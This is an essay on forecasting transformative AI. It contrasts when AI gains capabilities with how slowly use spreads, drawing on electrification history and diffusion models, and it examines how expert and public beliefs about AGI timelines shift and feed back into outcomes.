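A forecast of when AI will be able to do something doesn't predict when people will use it for that. OpenAI released the first reasoning model, trained with a new method, in September 2024, around the time progress on benchmarks sped up. Yet almost a year after ChatGPT got such models, fewer than 1% of its users were using them on any given day, as the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025). Then OpenAI launched GPT-5 with a feature that picked the model automatically, and use of reasoning models rose sharply.

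Forecasters of transformative AI need to predict both when AI will gain a capability and when that capability will be widely used. The economic sceptics in the review by Sarma and colleagues expect a long gap between the two.

### How a sudden invention can spread smoothly

The marketing researcher Frank Bass published the best-known equation for diffusion, the spread of a technology through its possible users, in 1969:

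dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

F is the share of eventual users who have adopted the product by time t, so 1 − F is the share who have not. The coefficient p is the rate at which people adopt it independently, perhaps after seeing an advertisement. The coefficient q measures how strongly existing users influence people who have not yet adopted. If q is zero, adoption is fastest on the first day and then slows. If q is much larger than p, adoption follows an S-curve.

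Suppose that an invention appears overnight and works perfectly from the start, with p = 0.01 and q = 0.4 per year (numbers chosen only for illustration). Starting from no users, the equation gives

F(t) = (1 − e^(−(p + q)t)) / (1 + (q/p)·e^(−(p + q)t))

About 1% of eventual users have the invention after one year, 14% after five, 59% after ten and 92% after fifteen. Adoption is fastest after nine years, when the share still grows by only about 10.5 percentage points a year. Use therefore never jumps, even though capability jumped on the first day. If a much better version came out in year five and doubled both p and q, there would be a trend break in use but still no jump, with growth rising from 5.7 to 11.4 percentage points a year.

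The equation is less helpful for predicting how far a new product will spread, because F is a share of eventual users and nobody knows in advance how many there will be. Early data are rarely enough to determine that number, as with the ceiling of any other S-curve. Someone who tried the product also counts the same in the equation as a company that reorganized its work around it.

### Why electric motors took forty years

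In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long metal shafts hung from the ceiling, and belts carried the power to rows of machines below. If the engine or a main shaft broke, a whole room or the whole factory stopped. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how American manufacturers replaced this system in stages.

- **One large motor.** From the 1880s, some owners swapped the steam engine for an electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. In textile mills a single motor could drive more than a thousand looms.
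- **Group drive.** Owners then gave each group of machines its own motor and a shorter shaft.
- **Unit drive.** Finally, each machine got its own motor, and the shafts disappeared.

Most of the benefit came with the last stage. Without overhead shafts, a factory could be a light, single-storey building with its machines arranged in the order of the work. Materials moved through it faster, and managers could change one section without stopping the rest.

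According to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?*, factories first used electric motors around 1883, but by 1900 motors supplied less than 5% of their mechanical power. The economic historian Paul David made this delay famous among people puzzled by computers. David (1990) points out that 1900 was about as long after Edison's light bulb as 1990 was after the first microprocessor, and that motors took roughly two decades after 1900 to supply half of factories' mechanical power.

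Electricity took just as long to raise productivity. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) found that manufacturing output per unit of labour and capital grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades. From 1919 to 1929 it grew by more than 5% a year, and growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups. Over the same decade, electricity's share of factory power rose from just over half to nearly 80%.

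Owners had good reason to wait, because their old factories still worked and replacing them would have lost money. Electricity became much cheaper only after about 1914, and the investment boom of the 1920s then paid for new buildings. Higher wages also contributed to the surge. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and real industrial wages after 1920 were 50% to 70% higher than a decade earlier, which pushed employers to use labour more efficiently. David and Wright think electrification and higher wages reinforced each other. Forty years is therefore a poor estimate of how long a new technology naturally takes to spread.

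A forecaster could have predicted the direction of this change long before it happened. By the late 1890s, engineers were complaining that shafts wasted power and proposing to arrange machines in groups with their own motors. The date was harder to predict because it depended on electricity prices, wages and immigration law. Cheaper electricity was probably the best late sign, and it came only a few years before the surge.

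### Installation, crash and deployment

The economist Carlota Perez found a similar delay in whole economies. *Technological revolutions and techno-economic paradigms* (Perez, 2009) defines a techno-economic paradigm as the shared idea of best practice that develops around a group of new technologies and spreads to industries that merely use them. The mass-production paradigm, for example, included standard products and strict hierarchies, and by the 1960s government ministries were organised much like large manufacturers. Public institutions usually adopt such practices twenty to thirty years after firms do.

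Perez (2012), in *Technological Revolutions and the Role of Government in Unleashing Golden Ages*, divides each revolution into two periods of two or three decades. During installation, investors pour money into new industries and infrastructure, and inequality grows. A financial crash ends this period. After a recession of varying length comes deployment, when the technology spreads through the rest of the economy. Four of Perez's five revolutions have clearly dated crashes:

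| Start | Crash | Years from start to crash | Wait for the boom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arkwright's cotton mill, 1771 | Canal panic, 1793 | 22 | Short |
| The *Rocket* locomotive, 1829 | Railway panic, 1848 | 19 | 2 years |
| Ford's Model T, 1908 | Wall Street crash, 1929 | 21 | About 16 years |
| Intel's microprocessor, 1971 | 2001, then 2007–08 | 30 to 37 | Still waiting in 2024 |

The time to the crash is fairly regular in the older cases, but the wait between the crash and deployment is not. Perez attributes the variation to how soon governments rein in finance and support new markets. In 2012 Perez thought the computing revolution was ready for its boom. *What Is AI's Place in History?* (Perez, 2024) still described the economy as on the threshold of that boom. If deployment begins whenever politics allows, forecasters can't use the theory to predict when the next phase will start, even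 if they can use it to predict what that phase will be.

Because AI depends on microprocessors and the internet, Perez treats it as a possible third stage of the computing revolution rather than a new revolution, much as plastics were a major addition to the age of mass production. If AI is a late addition of this kind, it might spread faster because it can use infrastructure and habits that already exist. American carmakers took 24 years from 1954 to put air conditioning in 90% of new cars, while radial tyres, introduced in 1970, reached the same share in under eight years.

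### The argument that AI is a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor published their essay "AI as Normal Technology" in April 2025, two weeks after AI 2027 appeared. They expect AI to have profound effects, comparable to those of electricity, but over decades. Their argument has roughly three premises:

1. AI changes the economy when people use it, not when developers build it.
2. New methods have to become products, people have to learn to use the products, and organisations and laws have to adapt. Each of these stages has its own speed limit.
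3. Most of the limits lie outside the AI system, so making the system more capable does not remove them.

If all three are true, the economic effects will be gradual even if capabilities jump. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this, and say that readers should not have moved towards their view when GPT-5 disappointed people and should not move away from it if someone announces a breakthrough tomorrow.

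The best examples in *AI as Normal Technology* concern the delay between a new capability and its widespread use. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Narayanan's slides for the paper cite projections that radiology will grow for decades. Air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although everyone involved knows the drawbacks of delaying an upgrade.

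The first premise has an important exception. An AI company both develops and uses its own models, so AI can speed up AI research without spreading anywhere else. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed, which is an effect of this kind. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that faster research will not remove the obstacles outside the laboratory, but they concede in a footnote that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself. The argument therefore depends mostly on the third premise.

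### Two replies

One reply is that AI needs no new wiring or buildings because it reaches people through phones and computers they already own. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* opens its case for fast adoption with the fact that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. In Bass's model, p can be very large for such a product. If p were 0.5 instead of 0.01, and q were unchanged, 45% of eventual users would adopt it in the first year.

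Narayanan and Kapoor answer that "deployment is not diffusion", because having access to a tool is different from relying on it. ChatGPT gained its first 100 million users in about two months, then apparently took a year to gain the next 100 million. One would expect this slowdown from a product that curious people try at once. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that instant access has probably made diffusion slightly faster. "Slightly" seems too weak, because when everyone already has the equipment, one of the main causes of the delay in electrification is gone, even if the others remain.

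The other reply, which directly challenges the third premise, is that AI can do part of the work of adopting itself. Unlike an electric motor, which could not redesign a factory, an AI agent can connect old software to new, rewrite a procedure or teach an employee how to use AI. A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay asked what would happen if AI reduced the organisational bottlenecks their forecast depends on.

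How much time AI would save in its own adoption depends on what causes the delay. Suppose that adoption takes ten years, half of it technical work and half negotiation, regulation and building trust. If AI makes the technical half ten times faster, adoption still takes five and a half years. That is much longer than the months some people expect between AGI and transformation, but much shorter than "decades". Narayanan and Kapoor point out that many bottlenecks need collective action, and that in law and science, rivals may use AI mainly to outdo one another. They also describe OpenAI engineers visiting farmers to help them adopt its tools, which suggests that in 2025 AI was not yet doing much of the work of adoption itself.

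According to a comment on *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, Narayanan would change this view significantly if a fairly general personal assistant worked "out of the box" in 2025 or 2026. An assistant that needed no setup would remove much of the work of adoption. Agents can now complete long software tasks, which meets part of the condition, but it is unclear how general an assistant would have to be to meet all of it.

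### Use, revenue and productivity

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* (2026) collects surveys of individuals and executives. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* uses a large US Census Bureau survey of firms from November 2025 to January 2026. In these surveys, how widespread AI appears depends heavily on what one counts.

| Measure in the United States | Share |
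|---|---|
| People who use generative AI at all, May 2026 | 62% |
| People who use it every day | About 15% |
| Firms that use AI in at least one business function | 18% |
| The same, weighted by number of employees | 32% |
| Firms that use AI in more than three functions | About 8% |

Adoption is much higher among very large firms in information, finance and professional services, at 50% to 60%. Two surveys show individual use at work rising towards 50%, but a third shows it falling. Executives in seven countries expect little change. On balance, only 4% of firms expect to start using AI within three years.

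These numbers fit Narayanan and Kapoor's account fairly well. Individuals have adopted AI quickly, firms more slowly, and few firms use it throughout their business. But the surveys can miss AI that is built into other software, and they provide little information about how intensively the heaviest users rely on it.

Revenue does capture this, and it has grown much faster. Todd calls revenue the hardest benchmark to game, and some forecasters already use it as an input to their models. In the first three months of 2026, Anthropic's revenue grew at an annualized rate of 81-fold. The number of users cannot have grown nearly as fast. The leading companies' combined revenue is growing eightfold a year. If their number of customers grows by a quarter in that time, the average customer spends 6.4 times as much. Another sign of heavy demand is that the price of renting AI chips, which normally falls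 by about 30% a year, rose by 30% in four months.

Some customers' use of AI may already have intensified abruptly, without an abrupt change in the number of people using it. Todd doubted that Anthropic could keep up its pace, since there was not enough computing power to serve so much demand. Revenue also doesn't measure how much customers benefit, and some may be experimenting with tools they will later drop.

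The effect on productivity depends on both hours of use and the time saved:

productivity gain ≈ share of work hours spent using AI × share of that time saved

According to Narayanan's slides, generative AI is used in 0.5% to 3.5% of American work hours and raises labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. These figures imply a saving of 25% on each hour of use. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes Narayanan as estimating use at about one hour per working week. At that saving, one hour of use in a 40-hour week gives a gain of about 0.6%, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary revisions to economic statistics.

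The estimate is already out of date in one respect, because it counts the hours that people spend with AI, and an agent may work alone for hours after a person has spent five minutes instructing it. Imas originally wrote in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that AI's gains were not yet visible in national statistics, but changed this in March 2026 because a large upward revision to the data seemed to show signs of them. One revision is weak evidence, and David and Wright's account of the 1920s is a reminder that the statistics can't separate AI's effects from those of other economic changes.

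### Trying AI and reorganising around it

Most current use of AI resembles the first stage of electrification, when factory owners replaced steam engines with electric motors but kept the shafts. In a survey by the American Medical Association, a majority of doctors said they used AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% used a chatbot for help with a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. A hospital whose doctors dictate notes to an AI still has the same appointments, departments and queue for scans.

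Saving time on existing tasks can raise output only so far. If AI cut the time needed for all work in the economy by 25%, the same number of people could produce about a third more. That would be an enormous gain, but American manufacturing raised its output relative to labour and capital by about 76% in the 1920s. (The comparison is rough because the two measures differ slightly.) For a much larger gain, AI would have to save far more time on each task, or organisations would have to drop some tasks and rearrange the rest.

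A better sign of reorganisation than the number of users would be firms using AI across many functions at once and changing who does what as a result. The share of firms using AI in more than three functions, about 8%, is a crude version of this measure. New firms may be worth watching most closely, because they have no old procedures to protect. Unit drive similarly spread when manufacturers built new factories, because the old ones were designed around their shafts. If new firms with only a few employees start taking business from much larger rivals, reorganisation will have begun, perhaps years before it shows up in national productivity.

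## How beliefs about AI change and spread

Opinions about when AGI will arrive can change much faster than companies can reorganise around AI. Expectations of AGI within a few years spread in early 2025, faded later that year and returned by February 2026. Predicting such swings requires some idea of why people change their minds. They may be responding to evidence, or they may change their minds only once enough others have. They may also have held the new opinion all along and only now feel free to say so. Or overall opinion may shift because younger people with different views replace older people, while individuals hardly change their minds.

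### Responding to evidence

A rational person changes a belief according to how much better the new evidence fits one hypothesis than another:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the hypothesis is true / chance if it is false)

A large, sudden change of opinion can be reasonable. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that AI is on a fast path. On that path, AI has a 40% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by the end of 2026. If AI is not on that path, the chance is 2.5%. If AI does solve one by then, the forecaster's probability of a fast path rises from 20% to 80%. If it doesn't, the probability falls to about 13%.

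The forecaster in this example gave a solution a 10% chance, which is close to what real experts thought. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025) describes monthly forecasts by 339 experts from industry, universities and policy. The median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027, and a 60% chance by 2040. AI produced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026 and helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November, which gave the experts good reason to change some of their beliefs.

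If people respond only to evidence, their opinions should shift soon after surprising news. They may know which way their opinions will probably move, but the possible changes, weighted by probability, should average to zero. Someone who expects to be more confident next month, on average, should be more confident already. For example, if someone whose estimate is 20% sees a 10% chance of it rising to 80% and a 90% chance of it slipping to 13%, the average is still about 20%.

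### Waiting for a new generation

The physicist Max Planck thought that a new scientific truth wins when its opponents die and a generation grows up used to it. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) tested a version of this in medical research in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* They identified 452 eminent scientists, or "stars", who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active, at an average age of 61. For each paper a star had led in the last five years of life, a search algorithm found other papers on the same subject by any author. This gave 3,076 narrow subfields that had lost a star, which the researchers compared with 31,142 similar subfields whose stars were still alive.

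After a star scientist died, the star's former co-authors published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield than they otherwise would have. Other scientists published 8.6% more, which made up for the loss within five years. They published about 38% more papers that ranked in the most-cited 1%, but no more little-cited papers. Most of the growth came from papers that cited nothing in the existing subfield.

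Azoulay and colleagues think that outsiders were reluctant to challenge a leading figure. The stars do not seem to have kept rivals out by controlling grants or journals, since very few of them were in a position to do so. If reluctance was the reason, the stars' deaths changed who was willing to enter a field, but may not have changed anyone's opinion.

They also warn against applying the result to scientific revolutions. The studies they cite found little evidence that established scientists are slower than novices to accept a new paradigm. Their own evidence comes from normal science, where a powerful person can more easily hold back a modest new idea.

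Generational change is too slow to explain large shifts within a year. If 3% of AI researchers leave the field each year and the field grows by 10%, newcomers make up about 12% of it after a year. For these newcomers alone to move the field's average forecast for a milestone from 2060 to 2047, their own average would have to be about 1950, which is in the past.

Some of the best-known sceptics have also changed their minds. 80,000 Hours, a careers non-profit, cites the researcher Helen Toner's observation that Gary Marcus and Yann LeCun once thought AI able to replace a human worker was decades away, if it came at all. By 2025 they thought it was about ten years away.

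### Waiting for other people

Predicting AGI within five years can be embarrassing or professionally harmful when no one else in the department does, but much less so when a third of one's colleagues make the same prediction. The sociologist Granovetter (1978) studied such choices in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*. He defined a person's threshold as the number of others who must act before that person will.

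Granovetter imagines 100 people in a square where a riot might start. Each has a different threshold, from 0 to 99, for how many others must be rioting before they join. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, which brings in the second person, and those two bring in the third, until all 100 are rioting. If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the first person breaks a window and nobody follows. The two crowds are almost identical, but newspapers would describe one as a mob of radicals and the other as solid citizens watching a troublemaker.

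In general, if r(t) is the share of people who have joined by step t, and F(r) is the share whose thresholds are r or lower, then

r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

The process stops when F(r) equals r. Granovetter also tried thresholds that follow a bell curve with an average of 25. When the standard deviation is below about 12.2, at most about six people riot. Just above that value, nearly everyone does. The formula gives these numbers of rioters for standard deviations on either side of it:

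| Step | Standard deviation of 12 | Standard deviation of 13 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 6 | 4 | 10 |
| 9 | 4 | 23 |
| 10 | 4 | 45 |
| 11 | 4 | 94 |

No opinion survey could reliably distinguish a standard deviation of 12 from one of 13. Observers who saw three or six people rioting early on would not know which of the two crowds they were watching, and by the time a quarter of the crowd had joined, the riot would be almost complete.

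In a threshold model, opinion can therefore start slowly and then move a long way without new evidence, and similar groups can reach very different outcomes. If opinion about AI spreads this way, two universities whose researchers hold much the same views might have quite different reputations as believers or sceptics.

### Hidden opinions

The economist Kuran (1989) wrote *Sparks and prairie fires* to explain why revolutions surprise nearly everyone. In September 1977, sixteen months before Iran's monarchy fell, the CIA judged the Shah's position very secure. The following spring, the opposition leader Ayatollah Khomeini privately told associates that the Shah would survive. In early 1917, Lenin told an audience that older men like himself would not live to see Russia's great explosion, and the Tsar fell within weeks.

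Kuran's explanation is that people hide their opposition to a government while it looks strong. Each person weighs two things: the rewards of publicly siding with the larger group and the discomfort of saying something they don't believe. Let x be a person's private opinion, from 0 (entirely for the old order) to 1 (entirely for the new), and let S be the share of people they expect to support the new order publicly. In the simplest version, where both considerations carry equal weight and grow in a straight line, siding with the new order is worth S + x and siding with the old one is worth (1 − S) + (1 − x). The person switches when

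S > 1 − x

If everyone's private opinion is 0.7, they all prefer the new order, but nobody supports it publicly until they expect at least 30% of the others to. The old order then appears to have unanimous support. An event that convinced people that 31% were ready to switch would make everyone switch at once, without changing anyone's private opinion.

Kuran measures a society's "revolutionary potential" as the size of the possible shift minus the push needed to start it, which in this example is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. A regime with high revolutionary potential can look exactly like a safe one.

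After a revolution, the grievances become visible and historians find plenty of causes, so it starts to look inevitable. People also exaggerate how early they turned against the old order, because having opposed it is now safe and useful.

AI researchers might similarly have kept quiet about expecting AGI soon when their colleagues regarded the subject as science fiction. Kuran's model can be tested against surveys that publish only medians, since respondents have little to gain by hiding their views. If researchers already expected AGI soon, such surveys should have shown early dates before public statements did.

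### How far forecasts have moved

The surveys also shifted to earlier dates, but not before the public mood changed. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports that AI researchers' median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. Their median date for full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116.

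The two forecasts changed by 13 years and 48 years, but the expected waits shrank by nearly the same proportion. The wait for machines that outperform people fell 37%, from 38 years to 24, and the wait for full automation fell 35%, from 142 years to 93. Respondents seem to have concluded that AI was progressing about one and a half times as fast as they had thought, and to have applied this to both questions.

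ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the two surveys, so the obvious explanation for the change is that respondents were reacting to new evidence. However, the surveys did not follow the same individuals, and Sarma and colleagues note that rewording a question can shift the answers by 10 to 15 years. The organisers used the same definitions both times, so wording probably doesn't explain the change, but answers this sensitive to wording may also be sensitive to the public mood at the time.

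According to Sarma and colleagues, Metaculus forecasts for AGI went from about 50 years away to about five years away as of 2025, even for definitions that require abilities in robotics. The trend then reversed. 80,000 Hours reports that the Metaculus date for a strong form of AGI moved from July 2031 at the start of 2025 to November 2033 a year later.

The forecast date for AGI moved back by 28 months, but part of that delay may simply reflect the passage of time. Someone who thinks AGI has the same chance of arriving every year will move their median date back by twelve months for each year that passes without it. The expected wait grew by only 16 months, from six and a half years to nearly eight.

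The expert panel is newer than these surveys, but most of its questions concern AI's effects. The median expert on the panel expected AI to assist in 18% of American work hours by 2030, about four times the level when the experts answered. This forecast can't be compared directly with a date for AGI.

### What the swings of 2025 and 2026 followed

The shift towards early dates began after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1 and o3, in late 2024. In January 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company was confident it knew how to build AGI. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought AGI was probably three to five years away. AI 2027 appeared in April and reached a very large audience.

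80,000 Hours gives several reasons why the mood changed later in the year:

- Researchers had hoped that training on mathematics and programming would also make models better at messier tasks, such as organising an event. Mostly it didn't.
- More than two-thirds of reasoning models' improvement seemed to come from letting them think for longer. Companies had started from almost no thinking time and could not afford to multiply it so much again.
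- Reinforcement learning turned out to need enormous amounts of computation. A model might write hundreds of pages and learn from them only whether the final answer was right.
- Models improved in demonstrations much faster than they changed most workplaces, and made little visible progress on continual learning.

This is real evidence, and some of it concerns how long fast progress could last, which a chart of past scores can't show. But other evidence available at the time pointed the other way. The best ECI scores kept rising at the faster pace that began in 2024, and GPT-5 was close to the trend. The cost of matching an old result was also falling quickly. In late 2024 OpenAI spent about $4,500 per question to pass ARC-AGI-1, a difficult reasoning test, and a year later it matched that result for $11.

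The host of the 80,000 Hours podcast recorded this explanation on 29 January 2026 and admitted to not being very confident in it. It needed an update within weeks. Anthropic and OpenAI had released major models on the same day in early February, people without programming experience had been discovering what Claude Code could do, and many experts had again moved their forecasts earlier. Kuran would recognise the difficulty of explaining such shifts afterwards, because a writer can find respectable reasons for a change of opinion in either direction.

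Both moves towards earlier dates followed the release of new models. The move towards later dates had no such clear starting point, and seems to have come from disappointments and published analyses that built up gradually. Throughout, people could also see one another changing their minds. A new model, its reviews and other people's reactions appear within days of each other, so the order of events does not show whether people were responding to the evidence or imitating each other. Finding out would require dated forecasts from many named people and a record of whose opinions each of them followed.

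80,000 Hours thinks the 2025 shift toward longer timelines probably went too far, and that the 2026 shift back was probably doing the same. Metaculus forecasters, who have a reason to be accurate, moved their date by a little over two years during 2025, while podcasts and social media went from urgency to calm and back to alarm. This is what one would expect if people changed their views because of evidence but overshot by imitating each other, at least when they face no consequences for being wrong.

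There is less evidence that people were hiding radical views. In early 2025, some people made public claims more extreme than what they privately expected. Even the AI 2027 team expected a superhuman coder about a year and a half later than in its story. Since February 2026, the main new evidence has been METR's assessment of Anthropic and the mathematical proofs, and the AI Futures Project shortened its forecasts within days of METR's report. That also looks like a response to evidence, although forecasters who know one another can still make the same mistake.

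### AI 2027's largest error

AI 2027 predicted that AI's public salience, meaning how important it is in the public's mind, would rise as AI improved. When the AI Futures Project graded the scenario in August 2026, it checked this prediction against an opinion survey, which showed no increase. The project called public salience its biggest predictive error.

The forecasters wondered whether they had picked the wrong measure, because AI did seem much more prominent to them than it had a year earlier. They may be right, but forecasters who switch measures after their forecast fails can excuse almost any error.

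A similar measure shows how a survey could stay flat while attention to AI grew. In the Metaculus question *What percentage of Americans will consider AI or advancement of computers/technology*, forecasters estimate what percentage of Americans will name AI or computer technology as the country's most important problem in January 2028. Their estimate is 11.7%, compared with 19.3% in an earlier version from 2025. One participant pointed out that all technology issues together had stayed below 0.5% for three years, while immigration was at 14% and inflation at 9%.

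People can name more than one problem in a survey like this, but they will name AI only if it worries them enough. Someone for whom AI rose from fiftieth to tenth among their worries might still not mention it. If many people's concern rose like this over a few years, a single frightening event could make a lot of them start naming AI at once. A forecaster who extends a smooth curve would overestimate how many people name AI for years, and might then greatly underestimate it.

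Forecasters made the opposite mistake about customers. 80,000 Hours describes a study of predictions made at the start of 2025 by people with fairly short timelines. On average, they were about right about how well AI would do on tests, but they expected the combined annual revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, and it reached $30 billion. People can buy a useful product without agreeing on its importance to the nation, so spending and public concern can easily change at different speeds. In both cases, the forecasters understood the technology better than how people would respond to it.

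### New rules in theoretical computer science

Theoretical computer scientists changed their professional rules in 2026, as AI was proving major results in their field. STOC, one of the field's leading conferences, adopted experimental rules for 2027. Its programme committee explained in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* that AI had made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors may submit at most five papers, under their own names and in public, and each paper needs a video of an author explaining the work. Authors and reviewers may both use AI. Lance Fortnow recounts in *How Will We Judge?* (2026) that a group of professors also urged hiring committees to consider no more than three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, and to test how well the candidate understands them.

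This partly resembles the conversion Kuhn described, because the standard of success has begun to change. A new proof of an important theorem used to be good evidence that its author was an outstanding researcher. The new rules give more weight to whether a person understands the proof and can explain it.

In other respects, this shift is quite different from those Kuhn described. The two sides shared a standard that could settle the argument, which Kuhn's rival camps lacked. A sceptic who doubted that AI could prove deep theorems could check the proofs, or have a computer check them, by rules that everyone in the field already accepted. The field also did not have to wait for a new generation, because established researchers proposed the changes themselves.

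The new rules are also weak evidence of what most researchers believe, because even someone who thinks AI's role is exaggerated must make the video. A committee can change everybody's behaviour on the same day, so nobody has to go first, and the thresholds that might otherwise have delayed the change for years hardly matter. The hiring proposal is only a recommendation, so how quickly departments adopt it would be a better test of opinion. A department that ignores long publication lists while its rivals still count them may worry about looking foolish, which is the situation Granovetter's model describes.

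The rules also responded to a practical problem. The two previous conferences drew about 800 submissions, and the public list for 2027 contained 1,665. Reviewers would have needed a way to handle that many submissions, whatever they thought about the future of AI.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast of AGI, unlike a forecast of an eclipse, can affect when the event happens. Sarma and colleagues call this reflexivity. Predicting an early date attracts money and talented people, which may speed up development, but it can also alarm governments into slowing development down. Predicting a late date may discourage investors or make people complacent.

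Moore's law is the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at regular intervals. American chipmakers based their shared plans on it from the 1990s. Gordon Moore said it had become more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy, because every company believed it would fall behind its competitors if it didn't keep pace. Suppliers and customers also used the forecast to decide when to have their own products ready, and this coordination helped make it come true.

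A simple model shows why the direction of the effect matters. Suppose that most people expect AGI in 2055, and that if they go on expecting this it will arrive in 2045. More generally,

arrival = 2045 + k × (accepted forecast − 2055)

A forecast of when transformative AI will arrive can change the arrival date if people believe it. The size of this effect, k, is the number of years arrival moves when the accepted forecast moves by one year. In a hypothetical case, everyone expects AI in 2055, but it will arrive in 2045 if that expectation doesn't change. If k is 0.5, earlier forecasts speed up development, so a forecaster who convinces everyone of 2045 brings arrival forward to 2040. The only forecast that comes true once everyone believes it is 2035. If k is −0.5, earlier forecasts lead governments to slow AI down. Convincing everyone of 2045 then delays arrival to 2050, and the forecast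 that comes true is about 2048. Nobody knows the size of k for AI, or even whether it is positive.

How much beliefs about AI affect its progress probably depends on how much further progress costs. 80,000 Hours points out that by about 2032 a single model might cost $1 trillion or more to train. Investors would have to expect an enormous return to pay for that. If they lost faith a year too early, progress would slow and they would seem to have been right, even if the next model would have succeeded.

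Forecasters can avoid part of the problem by making a forecast conditional. Until August 2026, the AI Futures Project had not settled whether its dates took into account the possibility of governments slowing AI down, and some of its forecasters had assumed they did not. It now forecasts what will happen if AI development goes as fast as technically feasible. This separates the technical question from the political one but doesn't remove reflexivity, because a frightening conditional forecast could still persuade governments to act or companies to spend more.

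### Whether anyone could date a belief cascade

In Granovetter's model, cascades are difficult to predict even for someone who knows a great deal about the population. Suppose that in a large city exactly 1% of people have each threshold from 0 to 99, and that a crowd of 100 gathers at random. There is a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that nobody in the crowd has a threshold of 0, in which case nobody riots. There is a further 14% chance that exactly one person has a threshold of 0 and nobody has a threshold of 1, in which case only that one person riots. So about half of these crowds produce at most one rioter, because of who happened to gather.

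Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, found that this result depends on people following their thresholds exactly. They let people make occasional mistakes, so that the chance of joining is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(m(T − L)))

where T is the person's threshold, L is the percentage who have already joined, and m sets how strictly people keep to their thresholds. In Granovetter's second crowd, one person has broken a window and two people have thresholds of 2. If m is 0.2, each of those two has a 45% chance of joining anyway, so the missing person no longer makes much difference. With a little randomness of this kind, most of the unpredictability in Granovetter's examples disappeared, especially in large groups, and the outcome depended more on how strongly people wanted to act.

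This is encouraging for predicting whether opinion will eventually shift, but much less helpful for predicting when. Macy and Evtushenko also found that random behaviour can start a cascade in a group that would otherwise never have moved, but its timing then depends on chance. If a cascade has a 5% chance of starting each month, the average wait is 20 months, but the 90% range runs from one month to nearly five years.

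In Kuran's model, the relevant information is also hidden, even from the people who hold the opinions, because each of them knows only their own. He hoped that better polling could one day track how ready a society was for revolution, but warned that announcing a high potential for revolution might start one or prompt the government to prevent it.

Pollsters could look for a hidden shift in opinion about AI by asking people both what they think and what they think their colleagues would say. A large gap between the answers would suggest that opinion could move quickly. The Forecasting Research Institute has already asked its expert panel something like the second question. *Introducing LEAP* reports that the average expert predicted that 23% of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had followed the "rapid" scenario. The institute first presented this figure as the probability of rapid progress,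 and corrected it after a critic objected. The two can differ widely. If every expert privately thought rapid progress likely but believed that few others did, the answers to this question would be low, and the panel would be in a position like Iran's in 1977, just before its revolution.
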